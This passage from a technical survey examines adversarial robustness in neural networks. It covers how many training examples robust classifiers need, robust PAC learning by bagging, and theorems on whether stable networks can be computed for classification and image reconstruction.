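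The remedy also depends on how the network's weights represent its function. Leaving out the division by ‖w‖^(p−1) does not change which functions the network can compute, since the output weights can be rescaled to compensate. But when Min and Vidal trained this version with p = 3 on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, it was not robust. The pReLU network was also not robust when its initial weights were large. On the same data, neither a four-layer ReLU network nor a two-layer tanh network learned a robust classifier, so adding depth or switching to just any other activation was not enough.

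### Other optimisers

Gradient descent treats all directions alike, so rotating the clusters just rotates the network it learns. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so the network it learns also depends on how the clusters line up with the coordinate axes. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds that on certain Gaussian clusters, gradient descent learns a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin, whereas Adam learns a curved boundary closer to the best possible one.

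Rotating the data can remove this advantage. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that for any rotation, however small, there are problems on which Adam learns a linear boundary that generalises worse than gradient descent's. Part of the theory also replaces Adam with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. According to *Watch Your Step*, conclusions about sign descent hold for Adam only under some learning-rate schedules. It is therefore unclear whether Adam would separate perpendicular clusters that do not line up with the coordinate axes.

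### Two labels or ten on real images

*Feature Averaging* tested the effect of finer labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two-class tasks were to tell even digits from odd ones, and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. For each task, the researchers trained one deep network (a ResNet-18) on the two-class labels and another on the original ten. To compare them on the same task, they added up the second network's outputs for each group of five classes. The networks trained on ten labels were more accurate under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on both datasets.

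To test for averaging directly, the researchers took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network, and trained only the new layers. They used the average internal representation of each class as its centre. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, the weights pointed about equally towards all five classes in their group. With ten labels, each set of weights pointed mainly towards one class. The earlier training on CIFAR-10 had already helped to sort the images into clusters, but the pattern also appeared with representations from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The first result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the CIFAR-10 training.

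Raising p made Min and Vidal's networks more stable on the even-or-odd task and slightly more accurate on clean inputs. They trained with Adam, starting from weights of ordinary size. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theorem's mechanism cannot fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the units still learned a greater variety of patterns within each class.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are unstable even though they train on all ten labels. Yang and colleagues trained one that had 0% accuracy under attack. If averaging explains this, it must occur within classes, among features that the ten labels do not distinguish. *Feature Averaging* conjectures that networks combine many local, meaningful features into a single fragile one. It cites studies in which labels for the parts of an object made image classifiers more stable. These results fit the conjecture,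 but the paper's theorems cover only clusters with known, perpendicular centres.

Averaging of perpendicular clusters in the pixel values also cannot account for how small the perturbations that fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are. At most d vectors can be perpendicular in d dimensions, so √(d/k) is never below 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation of length 1 is 1.3% of the length of an input from these clusters. The networks that Fawzi and colleagues attacked failed at about 0.02% of the image's length, some 60 times smaller. Averaging could still contribute in a later layer if the earlier layers amplify the perturbation, but a two-layer theory does not describe that amplification.

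## How many training examples stability needs

On the clustered data of the previous section, copying the label of the nearest training example gives a stable classifier. The training set therefore contains enough information for stability, but gradient descent fails to use it. For other problems, the examples determine an accurate classifier but not a stable one, so a different training method or more computing power doesn't help.

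### One example for accuracy, about √d for stability

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found such a gap in one of the simplest classification problems. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and θ is a vector of length √d unknown to the learner. Each input is yθ with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate.

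Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A natural classifier is sign(w·x), where w is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples. Each yᵢxᵢ equals θ plus noise, so w is θ plus noise with standard deviation 5/√n in each coordinate.

One training example is enough for accuracy. With n = 1, the length of w is about 510, so a new example's score, counted as positive toward the correct class, averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 5 × 510 = 2,550. The classifier makes a mistake only when the noise is at least 3.9 standard deviations below average, which happens about once in 20,000 examples.

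An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower any linear classifier's score by 0.5 times the sum of its absolute weights. If w were exactly θ, that sum would be 10,000 and the attack would lower the score by 5,000. The remaining 5,000 is ten standard deviations of the noise, so a very stable classifier exists. But when w is learned from one example, the noise raises the typical size of a weight from 1 to about 4, and the attack lowers the score by about 20,300, twice the average score.

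| Training examples | Average score without attack | Loss from the attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12,200 | 93% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 43% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 0.4% |

The noise in the weights depends only on σ²/n. If σ grows like d^(1/4), one example is still enough for accuracy in any dimension, but n has to grow like σ², and so like √d, to keep the weights equally precise. With σ = 50 in 100 million dimensions, 1,000 examples give the same precision as ten examples with σ = 5 in 10,000 dimensions.

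Schmidt and colleagues prove this for perturbations of size ε in the ℓ∞ norm. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is at most ¼, then 64ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, and a single example is enough when ε is below ¼d^(−1/4). They also prove that every learning method has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) if σ is a constant times d^(1/4) and n is at most a constant times ε²√d/log d. A classifier that returns +1 for every input has a robust error of ½, so with this few examples no method does noticeably better than ignoring the input.

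The proof of the lower bound treats θ as random, with independent standard normal entries. After n examples, what the learner knows about θ is a normal distribution centred on

μ = n/(n + σ²) × (average of yᵢxᵢ).

As far as the learner can tell, a new positive example is therefore normally distributed around μ, and a new negative one around −μ with the same spread. If no coordinate of μ exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract μ from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier's error rates on the two classes add up to 100%.

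Each coordinate of μ has a standard deviation of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the d coordinates is roughly √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore works until n reaches about ε²σ²/(2 ln d), which grows like √d/log d. The perturbation is a multiple of the label-weighted sum of the training examples, like the vector z of Vardi and colleagues. Here it works against every classifier trained on those examples, because the examples do not determine θ precisely enough.

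The logarithm and the constants leave a wide gap between the two bounds. In 100 million dimensions, with σ = 50 and ε = 0.5, the proof shows that every method has an expected robust error of at least 44% with 17 examples, while averaging needs about 510 examples to reduce the error to 1%. In 10,000 dimensions, with σ = 5, the lower bound rules nothing out even for one example, because the largest coordinate of μ is already about 0.8. The table shows only where averaging fails, and another method might do better in those cases.

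The lower bound also assumes that the learner has no prior information about θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm could succeed with fewer examples by working well for the θ of real data and badly for most others. Real images may also have less noise than the model's data.

### Inputs with only two values

Schmidt and colleagues' second model is as easy to learn as their first without an attacker and much easier with one. Each coordinate is 1 or −1, and equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). They chose this model because almost all pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white.

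With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with the pattern of its class 60% of the time. If the learner uses w = yx from a single example, the score of a new example averages 400 with a standard deviation of about 100, so errors are again very rare. Every weight is 1 or −1, so changing each coordinate by 0.04 can reduce the average score to zero. More examples help a linear classifier only up to a point. Even with w = θ, the average score is 2,000, and a change of 0.2 per coordinate can cancel it. For perturbations below 3τ, Schmidt and colleagues prove that learning a stable linear classifier takes at least about ε²d/log d examples. When ε is of the same order as τ, this is again about √d, up to the logarithm. Above 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error.

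Adding a nonlinear step before applying w removes the problem. The step rounds every positive coordinate to 1 and every negative one to −1. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so rounding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with and without the attack.

This prediction held on real images. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed units that apply a similar threshold, and the network needed significantly fewer examples to become stable. With this layer, even ordinary training came close to the best stability known at the time for perturbations of 0.1 per pixel. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy leveled off with far fewer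 of them than accuracy under attack did.

### Filling the gap with unlabelled examples

The extra examples that stability needs in the first model can be unlabelled. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, analysed self-training, which trains a first classifier on a few labelled examples and uses it to predict the labels of many unlabelled ones. The final weights are the average of yx over the unlabelled examples, where x is the input and y is its predicted label.

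A wrong guess contributes −θ plus noise instead of θ plus noise. If a third of the guesses are wrong, the average is about θ/3 plus noise. Multiplying the weights by a positive number does not change a linear classifier's answers, so only the noise matters, and it shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. Moderate accuracy on clean inputs is therefore enough to start the process, and reaching it takes few labelled examples in this model.

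Carmon and colleagues scale the noise so that n₀ labelled examples give a clean error of at most one third. With labels only, 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) examples are enough for a robust error of 0.1%. Self-training reaches the same error with n₀ labelled examples and 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones. It uses 72 times as many inputs in these bounds, but the number of labels no longer grows with the dimension. Self-training still works if half the unlabelled inputs carry no information about θ, but it needs twice as many relevant ones, so four times as many unlabelled inputs in total.

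For CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled ones, used an ordinary network to guess the missing labels, and trained a new network adversarially on all the images. Its accuracy under attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a similar method that used only the labelled images. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set produced a network that was 96.4% accurate on clean images and 0% under attack, so the extra data helped only when the network was trained for stability. On SVHN, using the true labels of the extra images instead of guessed ones improved accuracy under attack by at most one percentage point.

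### Learning when the distribution can be anything

In PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the same number of examples must be enough for every distribution. H is a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a given architecture. For each input x, the attacker may choose any perturbed version in a fixed set U(x). The learner receives m labelled examples from an unknown distribution and outputs a classifier. In the simplest case, called realizable, some classifier in H has zero robust error on that distribution.

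The class H is robustly PAC learnable if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ, there is a number m such that, on every such distribution, the learner given m examples has robust error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. From here on, ε is a fraction of inputs, and U determines the size of the perturbations.

Ordinary PAC learning is the case where U(x) contains only x. If D is the VC dimension of H, then (D + log(1/δ))/ε examples are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor. A learner that chooses any classifier in H with no errors on the examples needs close to this number.

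The natural robust version chooses a robust minimiser, a classifier in H with the smallest robust error on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates this in practice. For linear classifiers, choosing a robust minimiser works as well as ordinary learning does. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defined a version of the VC dimension that takes the attacker into account and proved that it equals the ordinary VC dimension for linear classifiers and perturbations of bounded norm. For other classes it can be larger or smaller.

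### A class in which the learner cannot stay

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that for some classes a robust minimiser can fail however many examples it has. A robust minimiser is a proper learner, meaning that it always outputs a classifier from H, whereas an improper learner may output any classifier. Proper learners are good enough in ordinary PAC learning, but under attack, some classes with a VC dimension of only 1 cannot be learned by any proper learner.

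The construction starts with 300 inputs, all with the true label +1 and so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. H contains one classifier for every possible list of 100 of these inputs. Each classifier returns −1 at one secret point in the perturbation set of each input on its list, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a secret point.

All these classifiers label the 300 inputs themselves correctly, so their clean error is zero. The VC dimension is 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. Two secret points of the same classifier always get the same label, two secret points of different classifiers never both get −1, and every other point always gets +1.

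Now suppose the distribution is uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs, and the learner is not told which. The classifier whose list is the other 100 inputs has zero robust error. If the learner sees 100 different examples, it can choose a classifier with none of them on its list, which has zero robust error on the training set. The list must then consist of 100 of the 200 unseen inputs, and only half of those 200 ever occur. On average, 50 inputs on the list occur, so the robust error is 50/200 = 25%. If some examples were repeated, the average error would be higher.

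A larger training set solves this problem, but for any number of examples, the same construction gives a problem that needs more. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all sizes into one class. It still has VC dimension 1, but no proper learner can learn it robustly from any finite number of examples.

In the example with 300 inputs, an improper learner can easily succeed by outputting the majority vote of any three different classifiers in H. This voting classifier is not in H. No point is secret to two of the three classifiers, so at least two return +1 at every point, and the vote is always right.

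Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can learn every class of finite VC dimension D under any U. Their method needed about D × D*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. D* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in H for which suitable inputs produce every pattern of answers. D* can be as large as 2^(D+1) − 1, so the bound could be exponential in D. They asked whether the bound could be linear in D.

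The failure of proper learning matters less for digital images than the theorem suggests, because their pixels have a limited number of brightness levels. If an attacker has at most k perturbations of each input, a robust minimiser learns H from about D log k/ε examples, up to further logarithms. For example, if the attacker can change the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit by up to 13 steps in either direction, k is at most 27⁷⁸⁴ and log k is about 2,600. A robust minimiser would succeed on such images with enough examples, but the guarantee requires thousands of times as many as ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether realistic classes of neural networks have a gap between proper and improper learning.

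### Binomial bagging

The answer to the question of 2019 came in 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that for every class of VC dimension D and every U,

a constant × (D + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough in the realizable case. This is the same count as in ordinary PAC learning, up to the constant. If no classifier in H has zero robust error, the learner can instead come within ε of the best one, with ε² in place of ε in the formula. That too is the ordinary count. In both cases the bound is the best possible for all U together, since ordinary learning is a special case.

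Their learner is improper. It finds a robust minimiser for every subset of the m training examples, including the empty one, and classifies an input by a majority vote among all 2^m classifiers. They call the method binomial bagging because choosing a random subset amounts to tossing a coin for each example, which gives the subset's size a binomial distribution. Ordinary bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s, uses random samples from the training set instead of every subset.

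The main step of the proof is to count leave-one-out errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri start with m examples on which some classifier in H has zero robust error. For each example i, they apply binomial bagging to the other examples and check whether an attacker can make the resulting vote wrong on example i. They prove that the number q of examples for which the attacker succeeds is at most 60D, however large m is.

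For each example i among these q, let zᵢ be a perturbed version on which the vote is wrong. The vote is taken over the classifiers produced by the subsets that leave out example i, which make up half of all 2^m subsets. At least half of these classifiers must be wrong at zᵢ, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs there. Summing over the q points, the classifiers err at an average of at least q/4 of them.

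An average this high requires a fair number of subsets with many errors. Let g be the share of subsets whose classifiers err at q/5 points or more. These subsets have at most q errors each and the others have fewer than q/5, so

q/4 ≤ gq + (1 − g)q/5,

which gives g ≥ 1/16.

Next, consider which combinations of errors are possible. The VC dimension limits how many ways the classifiers in H can label q points. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, the number of combinations is at most (eq/D)^D when q is at least D, where e is 2.718. This grows only like a power of q, whereas there are 2^q conceivable combinations. At least one combination with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from a share of at least

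1/(16 × (eq/D)^D)

of all subsets.

But a subset that contains example i cannot produce an error at zᵢ. Its robust minimiser is right on every perturbed version of every example in the subset, and zᵢ is one of them. All the subsets that produce the chosen combination must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples. The share of subsets that do so is at most 2^(−q/5), the probability that q/5 coin tosses all come up tails. Comparing the two shares gives

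2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × (eq/D)^D.

The left side grows exponentially with q and soon overtakes the right. At q = 60D, the left side is 4,096^D and the right side is about 16 × 163^D. For D = 1 these are 4,096 and about 2,610, and the difference grows for larger D or q. So q cannot exceed 60D.

This limits the error on new inputs because a new example comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so the learner is as likely to fail on it as on a randomly chosen example that it left out. The expected robust error after m − 1 training examples is therefore at most 60D/m, or 1% for D = 10 and m = 60,000. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply the method to the first t examples for many values of t and take a majority vote over the results.

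The proof's only requirement on the perturbations is that a minimiser trained with an example is right on all of that example's perturbed versions. The perturbations can be large or small, and U(x) need not be a region around x. Individual minimisers may still have a harmful perturbation near almost every new input, as in the class with secret points, but the vote succeeds because these perturbations are in different places for different minimisers.

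### The same result from ordinary bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri credit concurrent work by Montasser (2026) with obtaining the realizable result slightly earlier. His paper, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, was published in August, a month before theirs. His learner picks a random t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and finds a robust minimiser for this sample. It repeats this about D* + log(1/δ) times and takes a majority vote.

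His proof instead considers the perturbation of a new example that makes the largest share of minimisers wrong, and shows that this share is small on average, of order D/m up to logarithms. If the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each minimiser, as in the class with secret points, the error need not shrink, but against a vote the attacker must choose a single perturbation that makes half the minimisers wrong.

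In the general case, where no classifier in H is perfect under attack, Montasser's bound contains extra logarithmic factors that Hanneke and Shaeiri remove. But he also proves a lower bound on the number of robust minimisers a learner must compute, assuming it can access H only through a procedure that returns them. For every D there are classes with D* = 2^(D+1) − 1 on which any such learner that computes fewer than D* minimisers can have a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time, however many examples it has. For D = 10, the learner may need 2,047 minimisers. For linear classifiers, far fewer are enough because D* is about as small as D.

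### Why a √d cost on one distribution is consistent with no cost in the worst case

Schmidt and colleagues prove that stability can take many more examples than accuracy, while the 2026 theorems state that it takes no more, up to a constant. Both results hold because the theorems compare worst-case numbers of examples, and Schmidt and colleagues compare the numbers needed for particular data models. Linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension d in d dimensions, so the worst-case number of examples is proportional to d for both accuracy and stability. In the first model of Schmidt and colleagues, accuracy takes one example and stability takes about √d, both of which are below d.

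In the 10,000-dimensional example, where θ gives a nearly perfect stable classifier, training on ten examples gave a robust error of 0.4%. Guaranteeing 1% with the bound 60D/m would take 60 million examples. A distribution-free guarantee must cover problems where even accurate linear classification takes about d examples, and on the hardest of these, defending against an attacker multiplies the number needed by at most a constant. On an easy problem, requiring stability can still multiply the number of examples needed many times over.

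The theorem also measures both counts by the VC dimension of one class. It shows that stability needs no extra examples beyond those needed to learn the class that contains the stable classifier. On real problems, that class may be far richer than the one needed for accuracy. The 2026 theorems are therefore consistent with *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, which gives problems where an accurate linear classifier is easy to learn and a stable classifier is not. That paper has a family of such problems for every size of training set, and any class containing the stable classifiers for a whole family has a VC dimension at least proportional to that size. For the grid patterns of Li and colleagues, the VC dimension is exponential in d.

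### From the theorem to trained networks

Exact binomial bagging is useful for proofs but impractical to run, since 100 examples would require 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, robust minimisers. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a random selection of subsets is enough. The number of minimisers needed for each t then depends on D* and grows only logarithmically with m. They can be computed in parallel, whereas the 2019 method had to compute its minimisers one after another. But each one must minimise the robust error exactly, and the theorem does not bound how long that takes, which the next section discusses.

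The theorem also does not cover gradient descent on a single network. In the realizable case, it assumes that each minimiser is right on every perturbation of every example in its subset, but the attacks used in adversarial training may miss some of these perturbations. The guarantee also applies to the minimisers' vote rather than to any single minimiser. Adversarially trained networks often do much better on their training images than on new ones (a later section gives measurements), which is compatible with a single minimiser being the wrong choice. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest voting among adversarially trained networks as a possible remedy but do not test it.

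The factor of 60 in the bound 60D/m also matters. Linear classifiers for MNIST-sized images have VC dimension 785, counting the constant term, so with 60,000 training digits the bound is 79%, worse than guessing between two classes. Two ReLU units can compute any linear score, so a network with at least two hidden units has a VC dimension at least this large, and the bound is also uninformative for any such network on MNIST. The theorem rules out a universal statistical penalty for stability, but it does not establish that the standard image collections are large enough.

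### Asking for slightly less

The learner no longer needs many minimisers if it may aim for slightly less than the best possible stability. In learning with tolerance, the attacker can move an input by r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier in H does against an attacker with the larger radius (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) prove in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* that, in the realizable case, it is enough to find one robust minimiser for the larger radius and smooth it. The smoothed classifier labels each input with the minimiser's majority answer over a ball of radius γr around that input.

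Smoothing removes secret points because a single point has no volume. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some point within r of x, the minimiser is wrong on at least half of the small ball around that point. The errors therefore fill at least a fixed fraction of the large ball around x, so a finite set of test points in the large ball would reveal them. The proof can then treat the attacker as having only finitely many perturbations. The learner does not need access to the test points.

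The number of examples is about

D × (log D + d log(1 + 1/γ))/ε,

up to further logarithmic factors, where d is again the input dimension. For digits with 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, the term d log(1 + 1/γ) is about 1,900. Before 2026, tolerance was a way to avoid the exponential dependence on D. Since bagging now needs only about D/ε examples without any tolerance, what tolerance still saves is the number of minimisers. It does not rescue proper learning, however. Ashtiani and colleagues construct classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn even with tolerance.

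They also count labelled and unlabelled examples separately, as Carmon and colleagues did for the Gaussian model. In the realizable case, the number of labels needed depends mainly on the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way while giving each input's whole perturbation set a single label. This number can be much smaller than D, because a class may be able to label many single points in every possible way but only a few whole perturbation sets. The number of unlabelled examples needed is still roughly the same as before.

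Probabilistic robustness relaxes the goal further by requiring a classifier to be right on most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats it as a balance between average and worst-case performance. In the class with secret points, this reduces the number of examples needed from unlimited to zero, since every classifier in the class is wrong on only one point of any perturbation set. Fewer examples are needed because rare perturbations no longer count as failures. But the noise experiments of Sutton and colleagues showed that adversarial perturbations are usually that rare.

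## Whether any algorithm can compute the stable network

The theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri bounds the number of examples their learner needs, but not the time it takes to find its robust minimisers. A stable network can therefore exist, and the examples can determine it, even if nobody can compute it. This can happen because no algorithm produces the network, however long it runs, or because every algorithm that does takes far too long. Mathematicians have constructed problems of both kinds.

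### Training data known only to finite precision

Computers store most numbers approximately, and even 1/3 has no exact binary form. Bastounis and colleagues therefore study algorithms that can read each coordinate of the training points only to within 2⁻ᵏ. The algorithm may choose k and increase it any number of times, but it must eventually stop and give an output that is correct whichever valid approximations it receives.

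The algorithm only has to output the scores that some network close to the minimum training cost gives to the training points, not the network's weights. Theorem 3.4 of Bastounis and colleagues states that, for every architecture and every randomised algorithm, there are training sets for which such a network exists but the algorithm's scores are wrong by a fixed amount, with a probability as close to ½ as we like. So no algorithm succeeds on all these training sets with a probability better than ½.

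The proof uses the points from the theorem on fixed architectures. Their labels alternate along the first coordinate, and the second coordinate is δ for label 1 and 0 for label 0. Suppose a network has nine hidden units and 30 training points, and that a near-minimal value of the cost function guarantees every score is within 0.1 of its label whenever a perfect fit is possible.

If δ is positive, however small, the network max(0, x₂/δ) fits every point, so the correct scores are within 0.1 of the labels. If δ is zero, all the points lie on a line, and a network with nine units cannot fit 30 alternating labels, so at least one score differs from its label by at least 0.5. The correct scores for the two cases therefore differ by at least 0.4 on at least one point.

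Suppose the algorithm reads 20 binary places, finds only zeros in the second coordinate of every point, and answers. Those readings fit both δ = 0 and δ = 4⁻¹⁰, about a millionth. Whatever the algorithm answers, it is at least 0.2 away from the correct scores in one of the two cases. Reading more places does not help, because a still smaller δ would produce the same zeros.

Random choices do not help either. If δ is so small that the algorithm almost never reads far enough to detect it, the algorithm behaves almost identically in both cases. No single answer is right for both, so its probabilities of success in the two cases add up to at most about 1, and at least one of them is at most about ½. The theorem holds even for an algorithm that can call on a device that returns a near-minimiser for any approximate data, so the obstacle is not that training gets stuck in a poor local minimum.

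Theorem 3.4 concerns minimisers of the training cost, not stable networks in general. In this example, nine units are too few for any network to be both accurate and stable. The larger stable network, with one bump per point, uses only x₁. An algorithm can build it for these 30 points from data accurate to 20 binary places. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether stable networks are near-minimisers of some robust training problem, and whether any algorithm could solve that problem.

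The theorem is also less relevant to digital images, whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, because a program can read these exactly and check whether a coordinate is zero. Bastounis and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing out that rounding during a calculation often has the same effect as a slightly wrong input. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) includes their theorem among cases where a computable network exists but no algorithm can learn it. It suggests quantisation, the use of numbers with few digits, as a possible way around such limits. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related theorem that no algorithm can approximate the loss-minimising weights of a certain shallow network, but notes that an algorithm might still approximate the function the network computes.

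### Image reconstruction and the missing digit

A stronger result about stable networks comes from medical imaging. A magnetic resonance scanner can save time by recording only m measurements of an image with N values, where m is smaller than N. The measurements are y = Ax, where x is the image and A is a known matrix. Many images then fit the same measurements. A standard method picks one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours images with few non-zero entries.

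Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, asked whether an algorithm can train a network to make this choice. They prove that an accurate network always exists for a finite set of measurements. But for every whole number K of at least 3 and every L, they construct a class of well-conditioned problems with these properties:

- No algorithm produces networks with an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ on the whole class, and no randomised algorithm does so with a probability better than ½.
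- Some algorithm achieves an error of 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾, but any algorithm that does so needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm achieves an error of 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻²⁾ with only L training data.

No algorithm can compute a network that achieves K correct digits. Achieving K − 1 digits is possible but can require arbitrarily large amounts of training data, while K − 2 digits require only a limited amount. Each training datum consists of approximations to a measurement vector and to the matrix A, so "more data" can mean more precise approximations of the same measurements.

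An image with only two values shows how an algorithm can guarantee two digits of accuracy but not three. Suppose the single measurement is x₁ + ax₂ = 0.002. If a is slightly above 1, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 0.002/a). If a is slightly below 1, it is (0.002, 0). These solutions are about 0.0028 apart. If an algorithm cannot tell whether a is above or below 1, its output will be at least 0.0014 away from one of them, so it cannot guarantee an error of 0.001. It can guarantee an error of 0.01, since even a completely black image is that close to both solutions.

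Unlike the minimisers in Theorem 3.4, both solution rules in this example are stable, so a small change in the measurement changes the output by about the same amount or less. An accurate and stable network exists on each side of 1, but the algorithm cannot determine which one to use.

Colbrook and colleagues tested the prediction on a problem with 20 unknown values, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. They used LISTA, an existing type of network for such problems, and their own FIRENETs, described below. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, lists the distances from the true solution for three classes of problems:

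| K | Error needed for K digits | LISTA | FIRENET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Both networks reached K − 1 digits but not K. Improving the precision of the input from about a thousandth to about a billionth made almost no difference. The errors are of the predicted size, but two methods cannot confirm a theorem about all algorithms.

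### Conditions under which a stable network can be computed

The preprint of the same work, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, explains why stable reconstruction needs some restriction on the images. Suppose two images are a distance of 1 apart but their measurements differ by only 0.001. A network that recovers both must turn a change of 0.001 in its input into a change of 1 in its output. A network trained to be stable must therefore blur the two images together or get one of them wrong.

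Colbrook and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the images are nearly sparse in wavelets, meaning that each is approximately a sum of a few wave-like patterns at different scales. They also assume that A satisfies a robust null space property, which ensures that two sparse images with nearly equal measurements are nearly equal. They prove that, for common types of measurement, suitably chosen random sampling gives an A with this property with high probability.

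Under these conditions, their algorithm computes a FIRENET, short for Fast Iterative REstarted NETwork, whose layers carry out the steps of an optimisation method. Its input is the matrix A and a few numbers describing the sparsity, not a collection of example images. With a number of layers proportional to n, the error is at most a constant times

δ + e⁻ⁿ,

where δ now measures the noise plus the image's distance from an exactly sparse one. Increasing n by 7 makes the second term about a thousand times smaller. The bound holds for any noise of the stated size, including noise that an attacker designs.

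They compared a FIRENET with AUTOMAP, a published network for reconstructing magnetic resonance images. Using the original AUTOMAP weights, they searched for small perturbations of a brain image that would most damage its reconstruction, and the reconstruction became completely deformed. They then ran the same search against a FIRENET, with more careful tuning and perturbations at least as large. The resulting errors were no larger in order of magnitude than the perturbations. Adding 25 FIRENET layers after AUTOMAP also removed the damage.

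This comparison used the same image and measurements for both networks, and an algorithm did compute a stable network in that setting. The impossibility theorem therefore cannot explain AUTOMAP's instability in this test. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), by another group, also concludes from this work that whether an algorithm can compute a reconstruction network depends on the conditions.

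Stability can still reduce accuracy. Colbrook and colleagues trained a U-net, a common image-processing network, on pictures of ellipses with noisy measurements. The network was stable under the worst perturbations they found. But when they added a small detail unlike anything in its training images, as a tumour might be in a medical scan, the network almost erased it.

### Learning from averages alone

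Even when an algorithm exists, it can be too slow. Finding the best weights is hard in the worst case even without an attacker. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 theorem of Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network whose two hidden units output 0 or 1 can fit a given set of labelled examples. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that training ReLU networks optimally is NP-hard even when they have no hidden units.

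Robust minimisers are in general at least as hard to find as ordinary ones, because ordinary training is the special case where the attacker can change nothing. But *The Mathematics of AI Winters* cautions that worst-case hardness does not make every practical instance hard. The hardness theorems also apply to ordinary accuracy, which training routinely achieves, so they cannot explain why stability is harder to achieve.

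Bubeck and colleagues show that, for the task mentioned in the first section, an accurate classifier is easy to learn but a stable one is not. Their proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which receive averages over the data instead of individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h over each class, with an error of at most τ. For example, a query could return the share of each class whose first pixel is brighter than 0.5. Answering T queries from real data takes roughly T/τ² examples, or 10,000 per query when τ is 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent fits this description because the gradient of the loss is an average over examples.

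The classes in the task differ only in a few unknown directions. Two distributions on a line illustrate the idea. One takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. The other takes the value 0 with probability two thirds, and −√3 and √3 with probability one sixth each. Both have mean 0, average square 1 and average cube 0, like a standard normal distribution, yet every value of one is at least 0.73 from every value of the other.

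Bubeck and colleagues use distributions with more points, which match more of these averages, and blur them slightly. They choose k perpendicular directions in d dimensions. Along each of these directions, the first class follows one distribution and the second class follows the other. Along the remaining directions, both classes are standard normal. With k = 100 and the simple distributions above, inputs of different classes are at least 7.3 apart, so someone who knows the directions can classify correctly under perturbations of length up to 3.6.

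To a learner who does not know the hidden directions, both classes look almost exactly normal. A query reveals a difference only if it happens to involve those directions. The number of nearly perpendicular candidates for the hidden set grows exponentially with a power of d, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the error in each average is exponentially small.

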